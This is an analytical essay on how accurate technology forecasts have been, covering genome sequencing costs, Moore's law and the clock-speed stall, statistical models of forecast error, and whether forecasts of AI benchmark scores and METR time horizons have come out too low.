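The Human Genome Project, which produced the first full sequence, finished about two years early and 10% under budget. At a workshop in 1985, scientists had expected such a project to take ten to twenty years and cost about $100 million. It did take that long, but it cost 27 times as much. The cost comparison is a little unfair, because the total also covers mapping, work on other organisms and research on ethics. NHGRI estimates that the sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion, which is still five to ten times the 1985 estimate.

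The hundredfold target comes from a July 2002 meeting, summarised in NHGRI's *Sequencing and Re-Sequencing the Biome!* (2002). Costs had fallen steadily since 1990, from about $10 per base to nine cents. Participants thought a further hundredfold fall was possible within five years, mostly by combining existing technologies. Five years later, the cost per genome had fallen only about sevenfold. The new machines arrived the following January, and by October 2008 the cost had fallen a hundredfold, a little over a year late.

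In October 2004 NHGRI (2004) awarded more than $38 million in grants for new sequencing methods. It expected the technologies that eleven teams were developing to cut the cost of a genome to about $100,000 within five years. The cost was $108,065 in July 2009 and $70,333 in October, so the forecast was almost exactly right. In October 2007 it would have looked hopeless, because in three years the cost had fallen only from $18.5 million to $7.1 million, and it had to fall by another factor of 71 in the remaining two.

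NHGRI forecast the cost far more accurately than a trend line, which would have given more than $2 million for 2009. It knew which new methods were in development and was funding some of them. But its target was partly a plan, and its funding could have helped make the forecast come true.

NHGRI gave no date for its longer-term goal of a $1,000 genome, but the National Research Council's *The Genomic Revolution* (2006) described a goal of reaching it within ten years. By the end of 2015 the cost was within 25% of the target, but it did not fall below $1,000 until 2019. Because costs were no longer falling quickly, this small gap made the goal about three years late. Commercial prices were often slightly below NHGRI's costs, so some customers may have paid less than $1,000 before 2019.

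The Archon Genomics X Prize set a target that later lost its purpose. XPRIZE launched the prize in 2006, offering $10 million to a team that could sequence 100 human genomes in 30 days for no more than $10,000 each. The cost per genome reported by NHGRI fell below $10,000 in 2011. According to Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*, the organisers had by then changed the goal to $1,000 a genome and attracted only two entrants. They cancelled the prize in 2013, their first such cancellation.

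XPRIZE says the industry had already exceeded the original goals, including the one for accuracy. The industry had clearly beaten the $10,000 cost target, but it was still far from the lower one, since NHGRI's costs in 2013 were above $5,000. The claim about accuracy is also doubtful. The prize allowed one error per million bases, but NHGRI wrote a few years later that most human genome sequences were still drafts, which have roughly one error per thousand bases.

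### From a sequence to a treatment

Predictions about medicine were much vaguer. In June 2000, when scientists announced the draft sequence, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Francis Collins, then NHGRI's director, said in 2004 that cheaper sequencing would "eventually" revolutionise medicine. These predictions can't be shown to be wrong because they have no dates.

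Anyone who took forecasts of routine medical use to mean the next ten years expected too much. In January 2010, sequencing a genome cost about one two-thousandth of what it had in 2001. Yet in a statement from that year, reproduced by Technology Networks, NHGRI still said that a $1,000 genome would make routine medical use possible. Participants in the 2002 workshop expected wide use in healthcare to take 20 to 30 years, until sometime between 2022 and 2032.

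Sequencing a genome is only the first step toward a treatment. Researchers have to compare many patients to find out which differences in DNA matter, and then somebody has to develop and test a drug. NHGRI's series leaves out the cost of identifying and interpreting those differences, so the cost it tracks could fall by a factor of thousands while the rest of the work stayed slow and expensive.

### Moore's law and its predicted end

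In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for at least ten years, which would take the number to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, the version now known as Moore's law.

That rate held well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up most of a chip. Doubling every two years from there gives 13.6 billion in 2016. Nvidia's P100, a large chip of that year, had 15 billion, according to AnandTech's *Looking to the Future*. Part of the growth came from bigger chips. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres and the P100 measured 610, so the number of transistors per square millimetre took longer than two years to double, on average.

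People have repeatedly predicted the end of this trend too early. Around 1980 many engineers doubted that manufacturers could use light to print features much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, but the industry passed that limit within about ten years. A speaker in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) expected transistor features to be only a few atoms wide within about twelve years, too small to shrink further. Manufacturers were still shrinking transistors well after 2014. The speaker did expect computing to keep improving, because he thought another technology would take over.

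The chip industry's own plans were also too cautious about transistor size. For years it published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set out what future chips would need to achieve. AnandTech compared old editions with the chips of 2016 and found that transistors had shrunk faster than projected. Dan Luu, a programmer who followed the roadmap around 2000, recalls that companies raced to beat it.

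### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The same roadmap was far too optimistic about clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. In 1997 processor speed was growing by about 60% a year. Bell and Gray calculated in *Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997) that if speed, storage and network capacity all kept growing at that rate, computers would be ten billion times more powerful by 2047. They thought it safe to predict only a 100,000-fold increase, or about 26% a year.

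Until its 2000 edition, the roadmap assumed that clock speed would double with each generation of chips. Processors reached about 3 GHz, or three billion steps a second, around 2004. If each generation took three years, continued doubling would have brought clock speed to 48 GHz by 2016, but the practical limit stayed at around 4 GHz.

The reason is heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly:

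*P* = *N* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch, *C* is the capacitance of each (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. For decades, engineers made transistors about 30% narrower in each generation, which also lowered the capacitance by 30%. They cut the voltage by 30% too, and could then raise the clock speed by about 43%. The power per transistor was therefore multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about 0.49. Each transistor also took up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times as much area, so the power per square millimetre stayed the same. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling.

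By the mid-2000s manufacturers could no longer cut the voltage much, because at very low voltages a transistor leaks current when it should be off. With the voltage fixed, the power per transistor stays about the same from one generation to the next (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). Each new transistor still takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre doubles. After three generations a chip would give off eight times as much heat from the same area. By 2007 manufacturers had settled on a maximum of about 120 watts for a typical processor, because stronger cooling cost too much and heat made chips less reliable.

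Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to build several processors, or cores, side by side. If they reduce both the voltage and the clock speed of a core by 20%, it uses 0.8² × 0.8, or about half, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one but can do 1.6 times as much work. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the move to parallel chips to these limits on power.

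Extra cores speed up a program only to the extent that its work can be divided among them. If half the steps have to run one after another, no number of cores can make the program more than twice as fast. Training a neural network divides unusually well because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so AI was among the fields that benefited most when the number of transistors kept growing on schedule after clock speeds had stalled.

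It is less clear whether the industry saw this coming. Luu recalls that engineers around 2000 widely expected the old gains in speed to end soon, and that lecturers discussed it in undergraduate classes. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, which compares editions of the roadmap, gives a different impression. From 2001 the roadmap stated that clock speeds would stop doubling in each generation and gave several reasons, but it did not include the limit on power among them until 2007. The stall was already known by then. Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chip company AMD, had shown a chart of the levelling-off in a December 2006 talk, *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*.

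Even the 2007 edition's forecast was too high. It started from 4.7 GHz and allowed growth of up to 25% per generation, which at three years per generation gives up to about 9 GHz by 2016. The 2011 edition cut the growth to 4%, though it had also changed how it measured clock speed. The roadmap had stopped forecasting the doubling before clock speeds stalled, but it made these later cuts only after the stall.

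### What reviewers of old forecasts found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to score each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a prediction that now seemed absurd). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

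Muehlhauser reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The best included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests that computers and communication were easier to predict because they were already improving steadily by 1967.

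Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of such estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they most likely meant that this share of the list would come true, in which case they were hugely overconfident. Their failed predictions were also overestimates of progress, since the innovations had not arrived. But a list of predicted inventions leaves out those that nobody predicted, so it will always make forecasters look too optimistic.

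The economist John Kay considered the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that anyone who had extrapolated the pace of change from 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. This is consistent with Albright's finding that computing forecasts did best, because his judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. One that arrived in 1975, or spread much further than predicted, still counted as a success.

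The same problem affects *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which assesses 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

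A stricter test gives much lower scores. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the lead time of the predicted date. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. NHGRI's $100,000 genome would pass this test easily, but the Hypermind crowd's forecast of a 50% score on MATH would fail because it was off by three quarters of the lead time.

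Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is the most direct evidence here on the direction of errors, and it counts against a general tendency to underestimate the pace of technology. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, though the reason is not clear from the data. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

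Experts had less of an advantage in an older collection of forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what followed and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The same was later true of forecasts about radiology and genome sequencing.

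Forecasters have also erred by applying a trend from computing to other fields. Luu scored the futurist Ray Kurzweil at 7% on a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86%. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual yearly gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not increasing. Luu's grades are one person's judgement, but this prediction clearly failed.

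### How far AI benchmarks are like these cases

The amount of computing power available for AI is the closest match to what the old computing forecasts predicted, and the AI 2027 scenario was roughly right about it. Benchmark scores are less similar because they also depend on what researchers manage to do with that power.

Scores on MATH behaved more like sequencing costs in 2008. Minerva raised the record in a single step, and extrapolating from earlier scores would not have predicted the jump. But NHGRI had announced years in advance which teams it was paying and what it expected from them, whereas outsiders learned of Minerva's score only when Google published it.

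Sequencing costs also show the risk of extending a new, faster trend. Todd's early AI forecasts were less accurate because he assumed a pace halfway between the old rate and the new one. After 2011, a forecaster of sequencing costs would have done better with that halfway pace than with the new rate. Neither case shows how long the current pace in AI will last.

Processor clock speeds stopped rising while computing kept improving, much as scores on a saturated benchmark level off while AI systems keep improving. A benchmark saturates when it has no questions left that systems get wrong, whereas clock speeds stopped rising because processors reached a limit that engineers could calculate from voltage and area.

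## Is the underestimation larger than chance would produce?

A forecaster can use a sound method, read the data correctly and still miss by a wide margin, as anyone who extended the trend in sequencing costs in 2007 or 2011 would have done. Before we call the misses on AI a bias, we need to know how far sound forecasts should be expected to miss, and how often chance alone would put most of the misses on one side.

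### How far a sound trend line misses

Researchers can measure this by *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, using yearly records covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six rules for how costs fall. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The choice of rule mattered little, because differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules. One rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it.

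Their own forecast of the cost of electricity from household solar panels, made with data up to 2009, shows how quickly uncertainty grows. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of such errors. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a *random walk with drift*, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of each shock persists, so if a lucky discovery makes costs fall faster one year, the next year's change starts from the lower cost.

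A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and if each has a variance of σ², together they contribute σ²τ. Her estimate of the drift is also imperfect, because past shocks affected it. Averaging over *m* years reduces that variance to σ²/*m*, but she applies the estimate τ times, which multiplies the variance by τ². The total is:

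variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Here σ, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, measures how uneven progress is. For solar panels it was about 0.15. With 33 years of data and a lead time of ten years, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or about 0.54. The error is measured in logarithms, so about two thirds of outcomes should fall within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast. The energy modellers' average projection for 2020 was too high by a factor of almost four, although it covered whole installations, not just panels.

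Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with lead time, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. They extended the formula to allow for this. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction, but at longer lead times progress was slightly slower than forecast.

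Forecasts that extend a trend therefore do not generally underestimate progress. One weakness of this result is that Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, so they may have excluded some that improved for a few years and then stalled. Including those would have added forecasts that overestimated progress.

### From one hour to 27

METR's 50% time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach just over 7 hours by November 2026, twenty months later. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 32 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

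The seven-month forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 3.7, or 1.31 in natural logarithms. The lead time τ is 1.67 years, and the past data span about six years (*m*). The formula gives the error a standard deviation of σ × √(1.67 + 1.67²/6), or about 1.46σ, so the smaller σ is, the more surprising the miss.

| σ | Basis | Range that should hold two thirds of outcomes | Chance of 27 hours or more |
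|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Transistor costs | 5 to 10 hours | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | Scatter in METR's data | 3.5 to 15 hours | 1 in 28 |
| 0.92 | Farmer and Lafond's rule for fast-improving technologies | 2 to 28 hours | 1 in 6 |

The last row uses Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. On average, σ was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (in logarithms). Doubling every seven months is a rate of 1.19, which gives a σ of 0.92. But the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of only 0.84, so the last row extrapolates beyond their data.

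The middle row seems the most reasonable, because Kwa and colleagues' trend line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and a line would typically fit a random walk this steep about that closely if σ were around 0.5. On that assumption, the miss was unusual but not extraordinary. If fast years also tend to follow fast years, as Farmer and Lafond found, the chance of a miss this large rises to about 1 in 17.

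The four-month forecast came much closer. METR had noted in its first report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, though it had only six models as evidence. A forecaster who used that recent rate would have had little more than a year of data. With *m* = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives a range from 11 to 92 hours. A short record reflects the current pace better than a long one, but it makes the forecast much more uncertain.

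Some people expected too much on the same measure. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, but the best system that month, GPT-5, reached a little over two hours. Cotra may have overcorrected in March 2026, when she raised her end-of-year forecast from 24 hours to more than 100.

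### When the tasks change

All these comparisons are valid only if an hour on METR's tasks means the same in 2026 as it did in March 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but progress between them now looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

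*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new tasks. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). New-task results should therefore be converted to the old tasks before they are compared with a trend measured on those tasks. A rise from one hour to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings, which would be about 3.9 on the old tasks, or a rise to 15 hours. The seven-month forecast would then have been too low by a factor of two. With σ at 0.5, the chance of such a miss is about 1 in 7.

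This conversion is rough because none of the seven systems had a horizon close to 27 hours. The tasks also changed again in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and tasks that were more open-ended.

The easy stretch below 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in their reanalysis may have exaggerated the pace between 2023 and early 2025, when leading systems passed through it. It cannot explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human times barely affect the pace, but it could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those people would have finished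 sooner than typical professionals, and recent growth would look slower than it was.

Cotra suspects the measure will break down for longer tasks. Very few jobs are a single task that takes a year. Most large software projects can be divided among many people, so a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by working in a team. A horizon of several hundred hours could then reflect good project management as much as further gains in ability.

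### A curve that was due to flatten

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) questioned whether the trend was exponential. In February 2026 they fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off. Their fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before the analysis.

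An S-curve reaches half its final height at the midpoint. Leading models had horizons of about 100 minutes at the fitted midpoint in mid-2025, so the fit implied a ceiling of little more than three hours. In December 2025, METR had already published a higher estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, though the interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours.

Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the early midpoint. They minimised squared errors in minutes. A curve that gives double the true value for a 4-minute horizon is off by 4 minutes, which adds 16 to the total. A curve that is only 20% off for a 160-minute horizon is off by 32 minutes, which adds 1,024. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and over such a short period many different curves look alike. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon instead, so an error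 by a given factor counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the two fits hard to compare.

They also offered a more detailed model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training to reason step by step. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of several such curves, with midpoints spaced over time, can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. Continued exponential growth would depend on a series of breakthroughs. Their fitted model stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

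METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that small differences in data from only the early part of such a curve can lead to wildly different estimates of its ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that early data cannot rule out a ceiling. Ge and colleagues make a similar point and present their model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

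Later results are evidence against the plateau. November's 27-hour horizon is well above both METR's original trend and the flattening curve, and a change in tasks could hardly explain the whole gap from three hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace also suggests acceleration, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

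These results show that the last curve had not levelled off by late 2026. They do not refute the idea of a product of S-curves, because the breakthroughs that Ge and colleagues thought necessary may have continued.

Growth on everyday work may be slower. In the company data that Naam used to criticise AI 2027, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

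### Twelve too low, three too high

To test whether forecasters generally underestimate progress, we can pool benchmark-score forecasts whose dates have passed, since one time horizon is not enough evidence. The table includes every set of forecasters for which the results of all benchmarks are known, and counts each benchmark once per set, at the first date forecast. It leaves out forecasts that AI has already exceeded but whose dates are still ahead, because including them would bias the count towards underestimates.

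| Made in | Forecasters | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind crowd | MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 | CIFAR-10 (robust) |
| 2022 | Steinhardt | MMLU | MATH |
| 2022 | Tournament on existential risk | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY | None |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
| 2025 | Expert panel | FrontierMath | None |

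Twelve of the 15 forecasts were too low. A *sign test* calculates how likely this would be if each forecast were equally likely to be too low or too high, like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses can come out in 32,768 ways, and 576 of those have at least 12 heads, so the chance of 12 or more low forecasts is 1.8%. The chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is 3.5%.

Two of the 12, the AI Digest forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were only slightly too low. Without them, ten of 13 forecasts were too low, and the chance of at least that many is 4.6%. By the usual statistical standards, this would still be evidence of a tendency to underestimate, provided the forecasts were independent.

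### How many separate surprises?

The forecast errors were far from independent, because a single new model can raise the record on several benchmarks at once and forecasters who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that *n* forecast errors have the same variance *s*², and that any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The variance of their average is:

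(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors were independent, it would be just *s*²/*n*. The *n* correlated errors therefore tell us as much about the average lean as this number of independent ones:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The table covers ten different benchmarks. If ρ is 0.6, ten questions are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent observations. A hundred such questions would be equivalent to only about 1.66, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1.67. If ρ is 0.2, ten questions are equivalent to about 3.6.

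The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and the true value could be lower. In the AI Digest survey, for example, respondents forecast too low a score on Cybench and too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, although similar models were raising both scores. We can avoid choosing a value by counting sets of forecasters instead of questions. Four of the five sets leaned towards forecasts that were too low, and the fifth, Steinhardt's two forecasts, was evenly split. If each of the four were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, all four would lean low one time in 16.

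Even that may be too generous, because these four sets of forecasts may reflect only two surprises. The Hypermind crowd and the 2022 tournament both underestimated the same rapid rise in language models' abilities. The AI Digest respondents and the 2025 panel both made their forecasts during the rise of reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to faster progress on several measures at once. If so, there would be a one-in-four probability of underestimating progress both times by chance alone.

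Agreement between methods can mislead as much as agreement between questions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law for the same technologies. In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size, so checking one trend line against the other gives a forecaster little protection against error.

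The evidence therefore suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI test scores, but two or three surprises that each affected many forecasts could have produced most of this pattern. A more convincing test would need several more years of forecasts, made after forecasters had adjusted to the effect of reasoning models, so that the next surprise could be in either direction.

Costa's audit found a similar shortage of independent evidence in the measurements themselves. Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but concluded that the public data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. Of 71 results and other quantitative records in the audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon work. Although 16 sources contributed, the data are equivalent to about 1.85 equally large sources (one divided by 0.542, the sum of the squares of each source's share of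 the records). METR's measurements share tasks and methods, so a flaw in those could affect all of them.

The audit also found a gap in the data for forecasting capability from computing power. Only seven of 62 AI systems had both a published estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR horizon. Most companies with closed models no longer disclose their training computing power, and METR had not measured any of the 35 open-weight systems (those that anyone can download).

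Benchmark revisions also cause problems because they may distort the measured gaps between systems. Six systems had been tested on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between them were either about the same on both tests or almost twice as large on MMLU-Pro, depending on the scale Costa used for the scores. Detecting a 10% distortion in the gaps would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

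Costa argues that a dated forecast should specify the benchmark version, the test conditions and how to compare results if the benchmark changes. The 62 systems are a chosen sample, so the exact shares might differ in another sample. The criticism applies most strongly to long trends such as the time horizon. It applies less to the forecasts in the table above, because each concerned one named benchmark on one date and could be graded without connecting different versions.

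### Which questions people ask, and which misses they report

People who design benchmarks choose tasks that current systems fail, since they learn little from a test that AI already passes. Scores therefore usually start low, so large underestimates are more likely than large overestimates. The record on MATH was about 7% when the Hypermind crowd forecast 12.7%. A record cannot fall, so the forecast could have been at most about 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. Even if the crowd's median had been equally likely to be too high or too low, its average miss would have been larger when it was too low.

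This explains part of the size of the misses but not their number, because the sign test ignores size. The choice of benchmarks could also affect the number. Contest organisers rarely ask about a benchmark once AI scores are near the maximum, when progress often slows and forecasters may overestimate it. SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark overestimated in the AI Digest survey, had a starting score of 55%, the highest of the survey's four percentage benchmarks.

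Selective reporting can make forecasters seem to underestimate progress when they don't. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 50 turn out too low and 50 too high. If writers cover 60% of the low forecasts, because fast progress is news, but only 30% of the high ones, readers will see 30 low forecasts and 15 high ones. A sign test on those 45 would give only about a 2% chance of so many low forecasts if errors in both directions were equally likely, as they were in the original 100.

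The forecasts in the table are less exposed to this, because organisers chose the questions in advance and published the results whichever way they went. Collections of individual predictions can contain more overestimates than underestimates. Adding the nine overestimates in *2025 in AI predictions* would bring the pool to 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates, although those nine cover more than benchmarks.

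The largest gap may be that contests can only include questions whose outcomes a computer or a marking scheme can check. Those are also the outcomes that companies can most easily train AI to achieve. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks with answers that are harder to verify. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who had expected AI to do both tasks well by late 2026 would have overestimated progress, but none of the contests in the table included a similar question.

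## What makes forecasts of AI test scores come out too low?

Two or three shared surprises may account for most of the low forecasts, but that doesn't explain why many different forecasters guessed too low on them. Forecasters and their critics have proposed several causes. Each implies which forecasters should err, on which benchmarks and when, so we can check it against past forecasts.

### An S-curve read as a straight line

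Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the questions are too hard for every system, then climb steeply, then level off near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with one formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the capability of an AI system, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows, and σ is the logistic function. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, but the estimated capability of the best models rose at a roughly constant rate.

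If capability rises at a constant rate, the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) grow by the same factor every year. Suppose the record score on a benchmark starts at 2% and the odds double every four months, or grow eightfold each year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| Actual score | 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |
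| Straight line from the first year | 2% | 14% | 26% | 38% |

A forecaster who draws the straight line is 31 points too low after two years. She expects the score to reach 57% after about four and a half years, but it does so after two. If she instead expects the first year's sevenfold growth to repeat, her forecast for the second year is 98%, which is too high. A straight line from the steep middle of the curve is also too high, because repeating the second year's gain of 43 points would take the record to almost 100% after three years. If forecasters extend straight lines, we should therefore expect their forecasts to be too low on new benchmarks and too high on benchmarks that are already halfway up.

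Part of this error is what psychologists call *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people fast-growing series as numbers or graphs and asked them to judge by intuition how each would continue. Their answers fell far short of the true values. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that showing people more data points did not help. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less.

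These studies are about intuition, but a forecaster can plot the data or use a calculator. If the bias affects AI forecasts, it should be strongest among the public. The public gave the lowest forecasts on FrontierMath in 2025, but it also knew the least about AI.

The flat start of the curve causes a different problem, because models can improve there without scoring higher. As Ho and colleagues point out, OpenAI's first two GPT models would both have scored 0% on FrontierMath, even though the second was much more capable. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most scores on those benchmarks come from this flat part of the curve.

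Todd admits to a version of the straight-line error. In August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that figure before the end of 2025. But this error doesn't explain the best-known misses well. When expressed as odds, the Hypermind crowd's median forecasts for MATH grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 each year, which is an S-curve of about the right shape. The crowd underestimated the pace, since the actual odds rose about 13-fold in the first eleven months.

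The 2025 panel did not extrapolate in a straight line either, because its experts expected progress to slow soon. They forecast that FrontierMath scores would rise by 12 points in about half a year, then by 12 points a year until the end of 2027, and then by less than seven points a year. If they had extended the first half-year's rate, their forecast would have reached 75% about three years earlier.

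### Expecting the older trend to return

The strongest evidence that progress sped up comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks using the formula above. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though its figures for models before 2023 are very uncertain. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

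*Reasoning models* work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last, so it was reasonable for Todd to forecast something between the two rates. He says he also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up further.

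We can estimate the error such caution causes. Suppose a forecaster in April 2024 expects the index to keep rising by 8 points a year, which would produce a system 16 points better in two years. If the index instead rises by 15 points a year, that system arrives after 13 months, so her error is 47% of the two-year lead time. If she assumes a pace halfway between the old and new rates, she expects a gain of 23 points in two years. That gain takes about 18 months, so her error falls to 23%.

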